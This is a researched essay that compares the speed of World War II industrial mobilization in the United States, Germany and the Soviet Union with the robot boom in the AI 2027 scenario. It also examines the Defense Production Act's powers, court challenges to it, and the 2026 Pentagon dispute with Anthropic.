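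Shipbuilding experience mattered less than one might expect. Henry Kaiser, a dam builder who entered the industry during the war, built nearly 1,500 ships in three years, about a quarter of the national total according to Macmillan's *Financing the War*. The government lent him $300 million for yards and factories.

Faster assembly still depended on the supply of parts. In July 1942 the government had to cut back the shipbuilding program because steel plate, valves, turbines and engines were in short supply. When the Maritime Commission turned to building faster ships in 1944, shortages of propulsion machinery and skilled workers limited output more than steel did.

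Synthetic rubber had no large peacetime industry to convert. Japan's advance through Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off most of the natural supply, and the government paid for 97% of the new industry's construction. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) gives annual output in long tons:

| 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,383 | 22,434 | 231,722 | 753,111 |

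Synthetic rubber output rose less than threefold in the first year of war, while companies were building the plants. It then rose tenfold in a single year as the plants opened, and leveled off at around 800,000 tons a year from the spring of 1944, nearly two and a half years after Pearl Harbor. At the end of 1942, the program had produced very little rubber for the money spent. A robot industry that depended on new component plants might look equally unproductive at first.

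### Machine tools and new workers

After the fall of France, a shortage of machine tools limited defense production. Merrill Meigs, who surveyed the aircraft industry for the Office of Production Management, found it the most serious shortage in the defense program. Every new or converted plant needed machine tools, and the companies that built them needed more tools and components to expand. Poor allocation made the shortage worse, since some critical tools went to the wrong firms while other firms waited.

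Solving the machine tool shortage led to a metal shortage because, according to the War Production Board, newly equipped plants could use more metal than the mills could make. Once metal supplies grew, components such as bearings, valves and small electric motors ran short. By 1944 the main limit was labor, though machine tools became a bottleneck again that year when the Army suddenly wanted far more heavy artillery shells. This sequence matters for any claim about a uniform speed-up, because relieving one constraint raises output only until the next one limits it.

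Munitions employment rose from 4.4 million in September 1940 to 10.2 million three years later. Many of the recruits had never worked in a factory. Aircraft makers hired them well before needing them, and experienced workers had to spend time teaching instead of building. Both held down output per worker in 1942.

Manufacturers had to keep training new workers because existing ones kept leaving. In 1943 they lost 7.3% of their employees each month, mostly to other jobs, up from 3.9% in 1941. Meanwhile, the armed forces grew from 1.6 million in 1941 to more than 11 million in 1944. By June 1943 a third of West Coast shipyards were behind schedule, and every production center was short of workers.

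Output per worker is where the mechanism in *AI 2027* could make the most difference. In munitions, it rose almost eightfold between September 1940 and September 1943, while employment rose 2.3-fold. The eightfold figure overstates the gain, because many workers in 1940 were preparing plants or working on unfinished goods. The real gain came largely from learning and longer production runs, and AI instruction might shorten the learning a great deal.

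### The dispute over feasible targets

In January 1942 Roosevelt set production targets far above existing output. The aircraft figures come from his address to the country, and the tank and ship figures from *Production Miracles*, an encyclopedia article on the war economy.

| | Target | Output | Share of target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 1942 | 60,000 | 47,836 | 80% |
| Aircraft, 1943 | 125,000 | 85,898 | 69% |
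| Tanks, 1942 | 45,000 | 23,884 | 53% |
| Tanks, 1943 | 75,000 | 29,497 | 39% |
| Merchant ships, 1942 | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Merchant ships, 1943 | 1,500 | 1,949 | 130% |

In a March 1942 memo, Simon Kuznets, a national income economist working for the War Production Board, warned that the whole program was larger than the economy could deliver. If plants started everything at once, they could also waste materials, for example by using steel for aircraft engines that would sit idle because there was too little aluminum for the airframes. The military's inaccurate estimates made the program nearly impossible to balance. The Army and Navy estimated that a four-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but the real figure was close to a million.

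Military leaders resisted cuts until the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the 1943 program in the autumn of 1942. They had some reason to distrust civilian caution. Nelson had doubted that industry could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, yet it eventually supplied forces over a million larger. Some targets were also deliberately set too high. In 1942 and 1943 officials inflated aircraft schedules to push manufacturers to produce more and to make sure the manufacturers received enough material. A missed target is therefore weak evidence of failure, but the copper estimate was plainly a planning error that better data and arithmetic could have prevented.

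### Rationing metal

A priority rating is a mark on a government order that requires the supplier to fill it before unrated orders. The wartime ratings ran from A-1 downward. Officials who did not want the blame for a late project rated everything A-1, and contractors did the same with orders to their suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them. The ratings set the sequence in which suppliers filled orders, but there was still not enough metal to fill them all.

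In 1942, the War Production Board next tried to track the use of 36 materials through detailed reports from manufacturers, under the Production Requirements Plan. Firms and officials fell behind on the paperwork, and the armed services ignored the limits the board tried to set on their orders.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminum. It worked as follows:

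1. The Army, Navy, Maritime Commission and other large users told the board how much of each metal they needed.
2. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors.
4. Contractors passed numbered allotments to their suppliers, who passed them on until they reached a mill.
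5. The mill filled orders that carried a valid number and reported its shipments to the board.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly data to test whether the plan sped up war production. It became compulsory only in July 1943, and they found no acceleration afterward in total munitions output or in the growth of output per worker. Munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak that July, and copper production had peaked in June. Many historians have treated the plan as the turning point of the production war, and the journalist Eliot Janeway credited it with the near doubling of munitions output between 1942 and 1943.

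In the third quarter of 1943, agencies distributed only 93% of the carbon steel that the War Production Board had allotted them. They would hardly have left the other 7% unused if steel had still been desperately scarce.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that firms changed their behavior when the plan was announced, eight months before it took full effect. They argue that the board had little credibility by then and that a warning of future rationing would have encouraged hoarding. They estimate that the plan could have raised output per worker in shipbuilding by at most 12%, and think the true figure was much lower.

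The timing argument is convincing about this plan but less so about government control in general. Production began to accelerate sharply in January 1942, when the government created the War Production Board, and the ban on civilian car production followed within weeks. Monthly output data cannot separate the effect of those orders from the effect of going to war.

### Idle resources, public money and private firms

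The American economy had a great deal of slack. According to Macmillan's *Conversion to a War Economy*, about one worker in seven was still unemployed. Factories were also running far below capacity. Estimates reproduced by Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that between 1940 and 1944, annual military spending at constant prices rose by $89 billion while other output fell by only about $19 billion. Growth in total output therefore supplied about four-fifths of the military increase, although wartime prices make these estimates uncertain. Munitions production also grew fastest in the months when the most people were out of work. A government that started with factories at capacity and few unemployed would have to take much more from civilian production, which is harder politically and slower where civilian and military products differ.

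The federal government paid for most of the new capacity. Its share of spending on new industrial facilities rose from less than a third in 1941 to nearly two-thirds in 1942. Aircraft makers' floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943. Private firms had little reason to build plants that would be surplus once the war ended, so the government took on that risk. Car companies made more than half of all aircraft engines and 80% of tanks and tank parts, but converting existing factories could not have met the military's demands alone. *AI 2027* describes its robot boom largely as conversion, whereas the American mobilization also relied on a huge construction program.

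Simple, stable designs also helped production. The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel with an old-fashioned engine, and yards could build the same design hundreds of times. The B-29 was a much more advanced bomber than the B-24 and took longer to produce in large numbers, with 92 built in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944. Each design change required new drawings, new parts and more training. Continual improvements by AI engineers might delay robot production in the same way, unless someone froze the design.

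Historians agree on most of these facts but disagree about who deserves the credit. Paul Koistinen does not consider the output miraculous. He argues that Nelson was too weak to control either the military or the industrialists on his own staff, and that a stronger civilian planner could have used more of the economy's potential. Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), stresses the government's role as financier, plant owner and regulator, which business leaders played down afterward. Arthur Herman, in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), gives the leading role to businessmen such as Knudsen and Kaiser, but also credits the Controlled Materials Plan with matching metal to orders. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the effort to a gold rush, in which the government offered good prices and firms and workers responded quickly. Aluminum output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1943 once federal contracts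 let producers expand at little risk.

Nearly all of these accounts agree that the government supplied the demand and much of the capital, while private managers ran the plants. That arrangement resembles the zones in *AI 2027*, where the state removes obstacles and companies build. The American record gives less support to the idea of a single planner running industry in detail, since the attempt to track 36 materials failed within months. An AI might succeed where the clerks of 1942 did not, but it would still need the armed services to accept the limits it set.

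The effect on productivity is the least settled point. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were only about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. Alexander Field also found that manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1948. Yet output per worker in munitions rose enormously during the war. These findings can both be true, because munitions plants started from a very low level and drew workers and materials away from industries that already ran well. The gain in munitions is therefore a poor measure of productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

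## Production records: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

The American government was slow to restrict civilian industry, partly because the public was divided about the war. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were dictatorships that didn't have to wait for voters, but only the Soviet Union mobilized industry faster than the United States. Soviet factories reached very high rates of tank and gun production within 15 months of the German invasion. German arms output peaked in July 1944, almost five years after Germany started the war.

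### Germany's late peak

Germany had a long head start. Its air rearmament began in 1933, and by 1938 military spending took about a sixth of national income, compared with 7% in Britain, by Harrison's estimates. Between 1935 and 1939 Germany bought as many munitions as all its future enemies combined. At first, rearmament took little away from civilian production because so many workers and factories were idle. From 1932 to 1938, national output grew by almost three times as much as military spending.

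The war production shares and weapon counts below come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. The munitions values are Goldsmith's.

| Germany | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production share | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | about 75% |
| Munitions, $ billion | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,200 | 3,800 | 6,200 | 10,700 | 18,300 |
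| Combat aircraft | 6,600 | 8,400 | 11,600 | 19,300 | 34,100 |

Between 1940 and 1941, Germany's war production share rose by 12 percentage points, but the value of its munitions output didn't rise. Military pay explains part of this discrepancy, and historians disagree about the rest. In 1941 Germany spent more on military pay than on munitions, while Britain spent more than three times as much on munitions as on pay.

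The economists Nicholas Kaldor and Burton Klein and the historian Alan Milward thought that Germany had deliberately held back from full mobilization. On their account, Hitler planned short campaigns, so a "Blitzkrieg economy" had to produce only enough weapons for each one and could leave civilian life largely alone. Full mobilization began only after the Soviet army had stopped the Germans near Moscow in December 1941 and the United States had entered the war.

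Germany was putting half of its national income into the war by 1941, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government was sparing civilians. Harrison himself accepted much of the Blitzkrieg account in 1988, when he described the German economy as full of unused industrial capacity and female labor. By 1998 he had adopted the historian Richard Overy's view that civilians were already under heavy pressure early in the war, and that any slack was due to waste inside the arms industry.

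Overy argues that Germany tried hard from the start but organized the effort badly. Factories made too many types of weapon, and the designs kept changing. Many contracts repaid a firm's costs and added a percentage as profit, so a firm that cut its costs earned less. Overy credits Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, with reducing the number of types, limiting design changes, dropping unnecessary polishing and lacquering, and making firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government also ordered a general switch to fixed prices, which let firms keep at least part of what they saved.

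Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), puts more weight on physical limits. Plants that Germany began building early in the war took a long time to add output, and steel and labor were short throughout. Weapons production could rise only as these plants opened and the regime found steel and workers for them. Many of the workers were forced laborers from occupied countries.

Of these three causes, only the waste that Overy describes is one that the AI managers in *AI 2027* could have largely removed.

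### The Speer "miracle"

Speer's ministry produced the figures that made his reforms famous. Its armaments index more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while the number of arms workers in Germany grew by only about 30%. Output per worker would therefore have more than doubled in two and a half years. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, point out several faults in these figures:

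- The ministry measured growth from January and February 1942, when output was unusually low, which made its later gains look larger.
- The index left out the strong growth between 1938 and 1940.
- It included arms made in occupied countries, while the worker count covered only Germany. In occupied Poland, arms output nearly quadrupled.
- It counted repaired aircraft along with new ones.

Budraß and colleagues then examined state auditors' reports on seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry, which accounted for about 40% of German arms production. They found that the important reforms had come before the war. Aircraft makers had worked under fixed-price contracts since 1937, and in 1938 the government told them to concentrate on a few types. Junkers, which designed the Ju 88 bomber, was already sharing its production methods with the other firms that built it. Most of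 the gains in output per worker came before 1942, as workers learned the job. After that, output grew mainly because firms added machines and people.

Aircraft may be a special case because the air ministry kept Speer largely out of its business until March 1944. Evidence from its suppliers therefore can't show how his reforms affected tank or ammunition production. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, partly answered this objection by revising the output and productivity figures for the whole arms industry. They found continuous expansion, with 1941 as the exception, and no break in 1942, and they call the miracle a statistical construct. For the aircraft industry, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, also show that investment in new capacity had started before the war. This early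 investment fits Tooze's account better than either of its rivals.

If Speer's reforms had worked as claimed, they would be the best historical evidence that better management alone can transform production within months. Even then the speed would have been modest, because a tripling in two and a half years means that output doubled about every 18 months, while American munitions output doubled in about six months at the 1942 rate. Management still mattered in the revised account, since fixed prices and fewer types were management decisions, but the benefits of those decisions arrived over several years.

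### The evacuation of Soviet industry

The Soviet Union was the only one of Germany's opponents to rearm on a similar scale in peacetime. By 1940 hundreds of civilian plants were already making ammunition, tank parts or special steels. But most of the specialized arms factories stood in the west and south, within reach of an invader. Soviet war plans assumed that the army would hold the frontier, so nobody had planned to move the factories.

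Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The next day, as Harrison recounts in *Industry and the Economy* (2009), Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving the factory to the Urals. On 24 June he ordered the evacuation of the country's main mill for tank armor, at Mariupol in Ukraine, and set up the Evacuation Council to organize the rest. Three senior officials, Lazar Kaganovich, Nikolai Shvernik and Aleksei Kosygin, then improvised the program.

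*Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives the usual official count of 1,523 large enterprises evacuated. Most left before the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in the summer and fall of 1942. Nearly half the plants went to the Urals, and most of the others went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia. Earlier research by Harrison and the historian John Barber suggests that the evacuation moved up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets.

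Workers had to dismantle the machines, load them onto railway wagons and reassemble them, often in places with too little power, housing or labor. It was hard to choose when to start, because leaving too early lost weeks of output and leaving too late meant the Germans captured the plant. Choosing a destination was also difficult, since wagons sent too far east couldn't get back in time for the next load, but the front caught up with those that stopped too soon.

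Railway wagons ran short because the Soviet evacuation needed about a million wagonloads, on lines that were also carrying supplies to the front. By early 1942 the whole network was moving only 36,000 to 37,000 wagonloads a day, a third of the prewar figure. At that rate, a million wagonloads would have equaled about four weeks of the entire country's rail traffic.

Restart times for relocated Soviet factories varied widely. The Kharkov tractor factory moved in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Other plants that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. At Chelyabinsk in the Urals, managers needed a heavy press for tank turrets. Installing it would have taken four to six months in peacetime. They brought in camp beds and food so that work could continue around the clock, and had the press running within two weeks.

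That is roughly nine to thirteen times the peacetime speed, well above the fivefold gain in *AI 2027*. But the evidence is a manager's memoir about a single press, and the foundations were already in place. A few urgent jobs can go that fast if everything else waits for them, as the idle plants did.

### The fall and recovery of Soviet output

The quarterly figures in Harrison (1994), *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, which are monthly averages, show how much the evacuation reduced production.

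| Soviet output per month | Jan.–Mar. 1941 | July–Sept. 1941 | Oct.–Dec. 1941 | Jan.–Mar. 1942 | July–Sept. 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 993 | 2,200 | 1,059 | 1,247 | 2,463 |
| Heavy and medium tanks | 265 | 477 | 384 | 715 | 1,549 |
| Light tanks | 83 | 184 | 348 | 845 | 818 |
| Guns | 1,247 | 4,605 | 5,644 | 7,990 | 12,781 |
| Shells, bombs and mortar rounds, millions | 3.8 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 |

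Soviet output of most weapons doubled or tripled within three months of the German invasion. The gains came from existing equipment, as factories worked longer hours, used spare capacity and drew on civilian plants that had made arms before. They did not last. Aircraft production halved in the final quarter of 1941 and didn't pass its earlier level until the summer of 1942, and ammunition output kept falling into the new year. The losses went well beyond the plants being moved. By the end of 1941, total industrial output was half the prewar level, and production of ball bearings and electrical cable had almost stopped.

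Soviet recovery depended on resources and industry already in the east. Before the war the area east of the Urals had only 7% of Soviet aircraft factories, but it had coal, metals and some of the heavy industry the state had built in the 1930s. The evacuated plants were set up around these, and by 1942 the area had 77% of the aircraft factories. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* reports that British and American military attachés in Moscow, who had predicted a rapid German victory, badly misjudged this industrial strength.

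Many civilian plants could also switch to arms because the state had prepared them for it. Ammunition suited this best because it had simple parts and was made in huge volumes. In 1943, two-fifths of ammunition workers worked for organizations outside the defense ministries.

Standardization came before the war as well. In the 1930s local engineers kept "improving" approved designs, which interrupted production and meant parts from one factory might not fit weapons from another. The government spent years forcing them to stop. The Soviet Union built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, and many of those in service in 1941 were unusable or were lost in the first weeks of fighting. But the factories had learned mass production by making them. By 1943, weapons cost about three-fifths as much per unit as in 1940, and Soviet factories were producing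 fewer models than German factories, in longer runs.

### The limits of Soviet mobilization

Harrison (1998) estimates in *The Soviet Union* that Soviet war production rose from 17% of the economy in 1940 to 61% in 1942, while the economy as a whole shrank by a third. As resources shifted to the war, total consumption halved and gross investment fell to zero, so the country was not replacing worn-out equipment. Food was so scarce that many people starved, mainly in labor camps and besieged Leningrad.

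During the war, the Soviet state could feed the army and arms workers first because it had forced peasants onto collective farms in the early 1930s, which gave officials control of the harvest. Millions died in the famine that followed. Harrison considers collectivization both a peacetime disaster and one reason the wartime economy did not collapse.

American and British aid later eased the pressure, supplying about 5% of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. Soviet factories made most of the army's weapons throughout, while the aid brought vehicles, radios, fuel and food. Aid therefore explains little of the jump in weapons output during 1942, but it helps explain why a collapse didn't follow. Harrison thinks that by the middle of the war the Soviet effort could not have continued for more than a few months without the victories at Stalingrad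 and Kursk and growing aid.

The Soviet recovery owed little to central planning. Leaders such as Lavrentiy Beria and Vyacheslav Molotov each took charge of an arms industry and ran it by decree, while Gosplan, the state planning commission, kept allocating supplies that no longer existed. The government gained full control of the labor supply only in November 1942 and restored central economic coordination that December, after tank and gun production had already leveled off. The American Controlled Materials Plan also took full effect only after most of the increase in output had occurred.

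Crash programs worked for weapons because states could divert resources from everything else. But the programs took so many workers from steel mills, power stations and farms that the arms factories risked running out of metal, electricity and food.

### Dictatorships and democracies compared

The table compares Germany and the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States. The war production shares come from Harrison. The munitions figures are percentages of each country's wartime peak, calculated from Goldsmith's values.

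| | Germany | Soviet Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the war | Sept. 1939 | June 1941 | Sept. 1939 | Dec. 1941 |
| Initial war production share | 23% (1939) | 17% (1940) | 15% (1939) | 11% (1941) |
| Fastest two-year rise, percentage points | 29 (1939–41) | 44 (1940–42) | 38 (1939–41) | 31 (1941–43) |
| Highest share | about 75% (1944) | 61% (1942–43) | 55% (1943) | 42% (1943–44) |
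| Munitions, first full year of war | 35% | 72% | 32% | 48% |
| Munitions, second full year | 35% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| Munitions, third full year | 50% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Entry to peak output | about 5 years | about 3 years | about 4 years | about 2 years |

The Soviet shares use prewar prices, while the others use current ones. The choice makes a large difference because weapons were getting cheaper and food more expensive. An official Soviet calculation, which used a narrower definition of national output, put the 1942 share at 57% at prewar prices and 38% at current prices.

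Britain and Germany are the easiest pair to compare, since they went to war in the same month. Over the next two years, Britain raised its war production share by 38 percentage points and Germany by 29. By 1941 Britain was making slightly more munitions than Germany with an economy about a sixth smaller. But Germany had started from a higher level, and after defeating France in 1940 it had less reason to hurry than Britain, which was expecting an invasion.

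The other Axis powers don't make the pattern clearer. Fascist Italy never devoted more than 23% of its income to the war. Japan centralized its economy heavily but reached its peak of 76% only in 1944, shortly before it collapsed. Harrison attributes both records mainly to lost imports and low incomes. He thinks keeping the parts of an economy working together under stress mattered more than detailed control. In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2001) likewise rejects regime type as the explanation for which states survived, since France fell despite being a democracy and the Soviet Union survived under a dictatorship.

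Coercion seems to have raised output less than its scale would suggest. Soviet military tribunals tried about 200,000 arms workers a year for leaving their jobs without permission. Yet output per worker rose in the arms industries of all the main powers and fell in coal mining in Britain as well as in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Harrison concludes that causes common to these countries mostly outweighed differences in their institutions and policies.

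Four countries are enough to refute the claim that dictatorships always mobilize faster, or that democracies can't keep up, but too few to measure how much regime type matters, because so much else differed. The Soviet Union had prepared for years and was fighting an invader who meant to enslave or exterminate its people. The United States had idle workers and factories safe from attack. Germany could take labor and materials from conquered countries.

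Regime type correlates better with how early each country committed to mobilizing. Germany and the Soviet Union were both spending about a sixth of their output on defense before they entered a major war, when Britain was spending 7% and the United States almost nothing. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* are also created before any attack, so those peacetime decisions may be a closer comparison than anything done during the war. They suggest that China could commit sooner than the United States, but give little reason to expect its factories to move faster once both governments had decided.

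## The Defense Production Act: its powers and the output they produced

A president who wanted to mobilize industry before any attack would need a law that applies in peacetime. In *AI 2027*, that law is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Presidents have used it since 1950 for aluminum, armored trucks, vaccines and baby formula, and the record of those uses shows how quickly the goods followed.

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Three of the original law's seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The other four lapsed in 1953.

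| Title | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first and allocate scarce goods | Survives |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed 1953 |
| III | Lend, grant and buy to expand capacity | Survives |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Lapsed 1953 |
| V | Settle labor disputes | Lapsed 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and real-estate credit | Lapsed 1953 |
| VII | Make agreements with industry and collect information | Survives |

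Without Title II, the President cannot use the Act to take a factory or a machine from its owner. Other statutes still let the government take over a plant that refuses a military order, mainly in war or when war is imminent.

### The three surviving titles

Title I is the legal basis for today's priority ratings. A supplier that receives a rated order puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain. Most rated military orders are graded DO, and orders for the few programs graded DX go ahead of them. Limiting DX to a few programs avoids the overuse that made the top rating of 1941 nearly meaningless.

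The allocation power in Title I is broader. It lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents have barely used it since.

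Title I is not much help with conversion. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, so a car maker could turn down an order for robots unless the department directed otherwise. Some agencies believe the Act lets them compel a company to make a new product. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power.

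Under Title III, the government can help companies expand by lending, guaranteeing loans, making grants, or promising to buy future output so that a company can risk building a plant. Section 303 is the clause behind most of this spending. Before using it, the President must find, among other things, that the product is essential to national defense and that industry cannot supply it in time without help, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

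Section 303 spending above $50 million to fix any one shortage also requires an act of Congress. The President can waive that rule in a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely harm national defense. Presidents Biden and Trump both waived it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Funding has limited use of the Act more than procedure has. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. That request is still small compared with the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend on AI.

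Title VII lets competing companies make agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. These agreements also take time to set up. President Trump delegated the power in March 2020, but the agreement with medical suppliers took effect only in August. Title VII also lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

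### Could the President transfer datacenters?

In *AI 2027*, officials first plan to hand rivals' datacenters to OpenBrain, and in the slowdown ending the President stops the rivals' AGI work and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. The Act covers at least part of this. Its definition of "facilities" includes nearly all buildings except farms, churches and private homes, along with services related to their use, so datacenters easily qualify. The Commerce Department's rules also describe a directive that can make a company stop producing something or divert its facilities to another purpose. An order to stop training AGI and run OpenBrain's programs instead would fit that description fairly well.

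Selling the datacenters is harder to justify. The President can use an allocation order to direct how a company uses a facility, but the power to take the facility lapsed with Title II. The President could perhaps make a rival run OpenBrain's work for a time, but the rival would still own the chips. It could sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and a court would be unlikely to accept the story's token payments unless the companies had agreed to them.

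As a milder option, the Pentagon could give OpenBrain a rated contract, and OpenBrain could pass the rating on when it bought computing time from its rivals' cloud businesses. Rozenshtein considers priority access to an existing product well established in law. But this would cover only the capacity that rivals normally sell, and many of the chips OpenBrain wanted would be ones the rivals kept for their own research.

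The transfer is therefore most plausible as a negotiated deal, as the scenario describes. A Title VII agreement might give the companies some antitrust protection while they worked together, though nobody has used one for anything like a merger of AI laboratories. If even one large company refused to settle, the President would have to rely on powers that courts have hardly examined.

### The major questions argument

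Evan Ward (2025) argues in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* that lawsuits could delay a mobilization for years. He runs an industrial base division at the Pentagon, so he has no obvious reason to want the Act weakened. He imagines a crisis over Taiwan in early 2027 in which the President orders the largest weapons makers to put new systems ahead of older ones and some foreign sales. The companies sue because they fear losing foreign customers, who provide about 40% of their revenue.

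Their case would rest on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022. Under it, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take an action of great economic and political importance, and broad wording may not be enough. The Court has used the doctrine against an eviction moratorium, a workplace vaccination rule, limits on greenhouse gases and the cancellation of student debt. The Act's wording is very broad, and there is almost no case law on what it permits.

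Ward tries to estimate how large an action must be to trigger the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court called the student debt plan's cost of about $500 billion staggering, and it had earlier applied the doctrine to an action about a tenth as large. Ward admits that a dollar threshold oversimplifies the doctrine. Still, the datacenters that OpenBrain would gain under the plan in *AI 2027* would surely be worth more than $50 billion.

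The Supreme Court also ended Chevron deference in 2024, under which courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Courts now decide for themselves what the law means, so they would defer less to the Commerce Department's rule on diverting facilities.

Rozenshtein replies that Congress plainly wrote the Act to direct the economy. That makes compulsion under it easier to defend than, say, using a student aid law to cancel debt. But he thinks the defense weakens as the government moves from priority access to existing goods toward demands for new ones.

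Another reply is that judges tend to defer to the President on national security. For this reason, Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects the end of Chevron to have only modest effects on foreign affairs cases. Ward doubts that a judge would treat a multibillion-dollar order to an American company as a foreign affairs case. The Supreme Court has also struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, although he had justified them as a response to foreign threats.

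The timing of a ruling matters as much as the result. Those tariffs had been in force for about a year before the Court ruled, which is longer than *AI 2027* allows for the zones to open and robot production to take off. But courts can also act quickly, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against President Truman within eight weeks of his seizing the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike. Ward treats that case, *Youngstown*, as the outer limit of the Act, though Truman had claimed a power under the Constitution instead. His lawyers had called the Act's requisition procedure too slow.

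The main risk to a fast mobilization is therefore that a judge suspends an order while the case continues. Refusing a valid order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Restraining orders exist to prevent harm that money can't repay. A rated order for missiles would do little such harm, so a judge would have less reason to suspend it than a forced transfer of a company's datacenters, which could end the company's main business before trial.

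### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company's contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept unrestricted military use. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would push other contractors to stop using Claude, or invoke the Act to make the company adapt the model.

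Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) separately confirmed the threat the same day, citing people familiar with the matter. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published two days later, Amodei confirmed the threat and refused to comply. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on its being essential to it.

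The Act's reach depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it only wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favors the government on this point. Forcing the company to retrain Claude would look much more like demanding a new product, and would raise the unsettled question of whether training a model is a form of speech.

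No court decided any of this. By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The ruling is some evidence that judges will defer to the Pentagon about AI, but refusing to buy from a company is legally easier than forcing it to sell.

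Anthropic's refusal, despite a credible threat and serious losses, fits poorly with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the companies settle. Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least some work, so most companies in a future dispute might settle, but a single company could still sue. Using the Act this way could also weaken its support in Congress. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that doing so would shatter the bipartisan agreement behind the law, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

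### What past uses produced

The Act can speed up production in two ways. A priority rating moves a buyer's order up the queue for existing supply, while Title III money can pay for a new plant or production line. Ratings tend to work faster, but they may delay other buyers' orders.

| Use | Invoked | Money | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War aluminum | Sept. 1950 | Up to $2.1 billion in federal borrowing, for all materials | New smelters from late 1951 | Twice the 1950 level by 1954 |
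| Mine-resistant trucks | June 2007 | More than $20 billion by 2009 | Already in production | About 1,200 a month by Dec. 2007 |
| Ventilators from General Motors | March 2020 | $489 million | April 2020 | All 30,000 by about Sept. 2020 |
| N95 masks | April 2020 | $133 million for three makers | Already in production | 3M at about 95 million a month by the end of 2020 |
| Operation Warp Speed vaccines | May 2020 (launch) | More than $10 billion | Dec. 2020 | About 300 million doses delivered by the end of April 2021 |
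| Infant formula | May 2022 | Ratings only | Already in production | Abbott's closed plant running again from July 2022 |
| Lithium for batteries | March 2022 | $90 million for one mine | Mine not yet open | None yet |
| Rare-earth magnets | July 2025 | $400 million of stock in MP Materials | New plant planned for 2028 | None yet |

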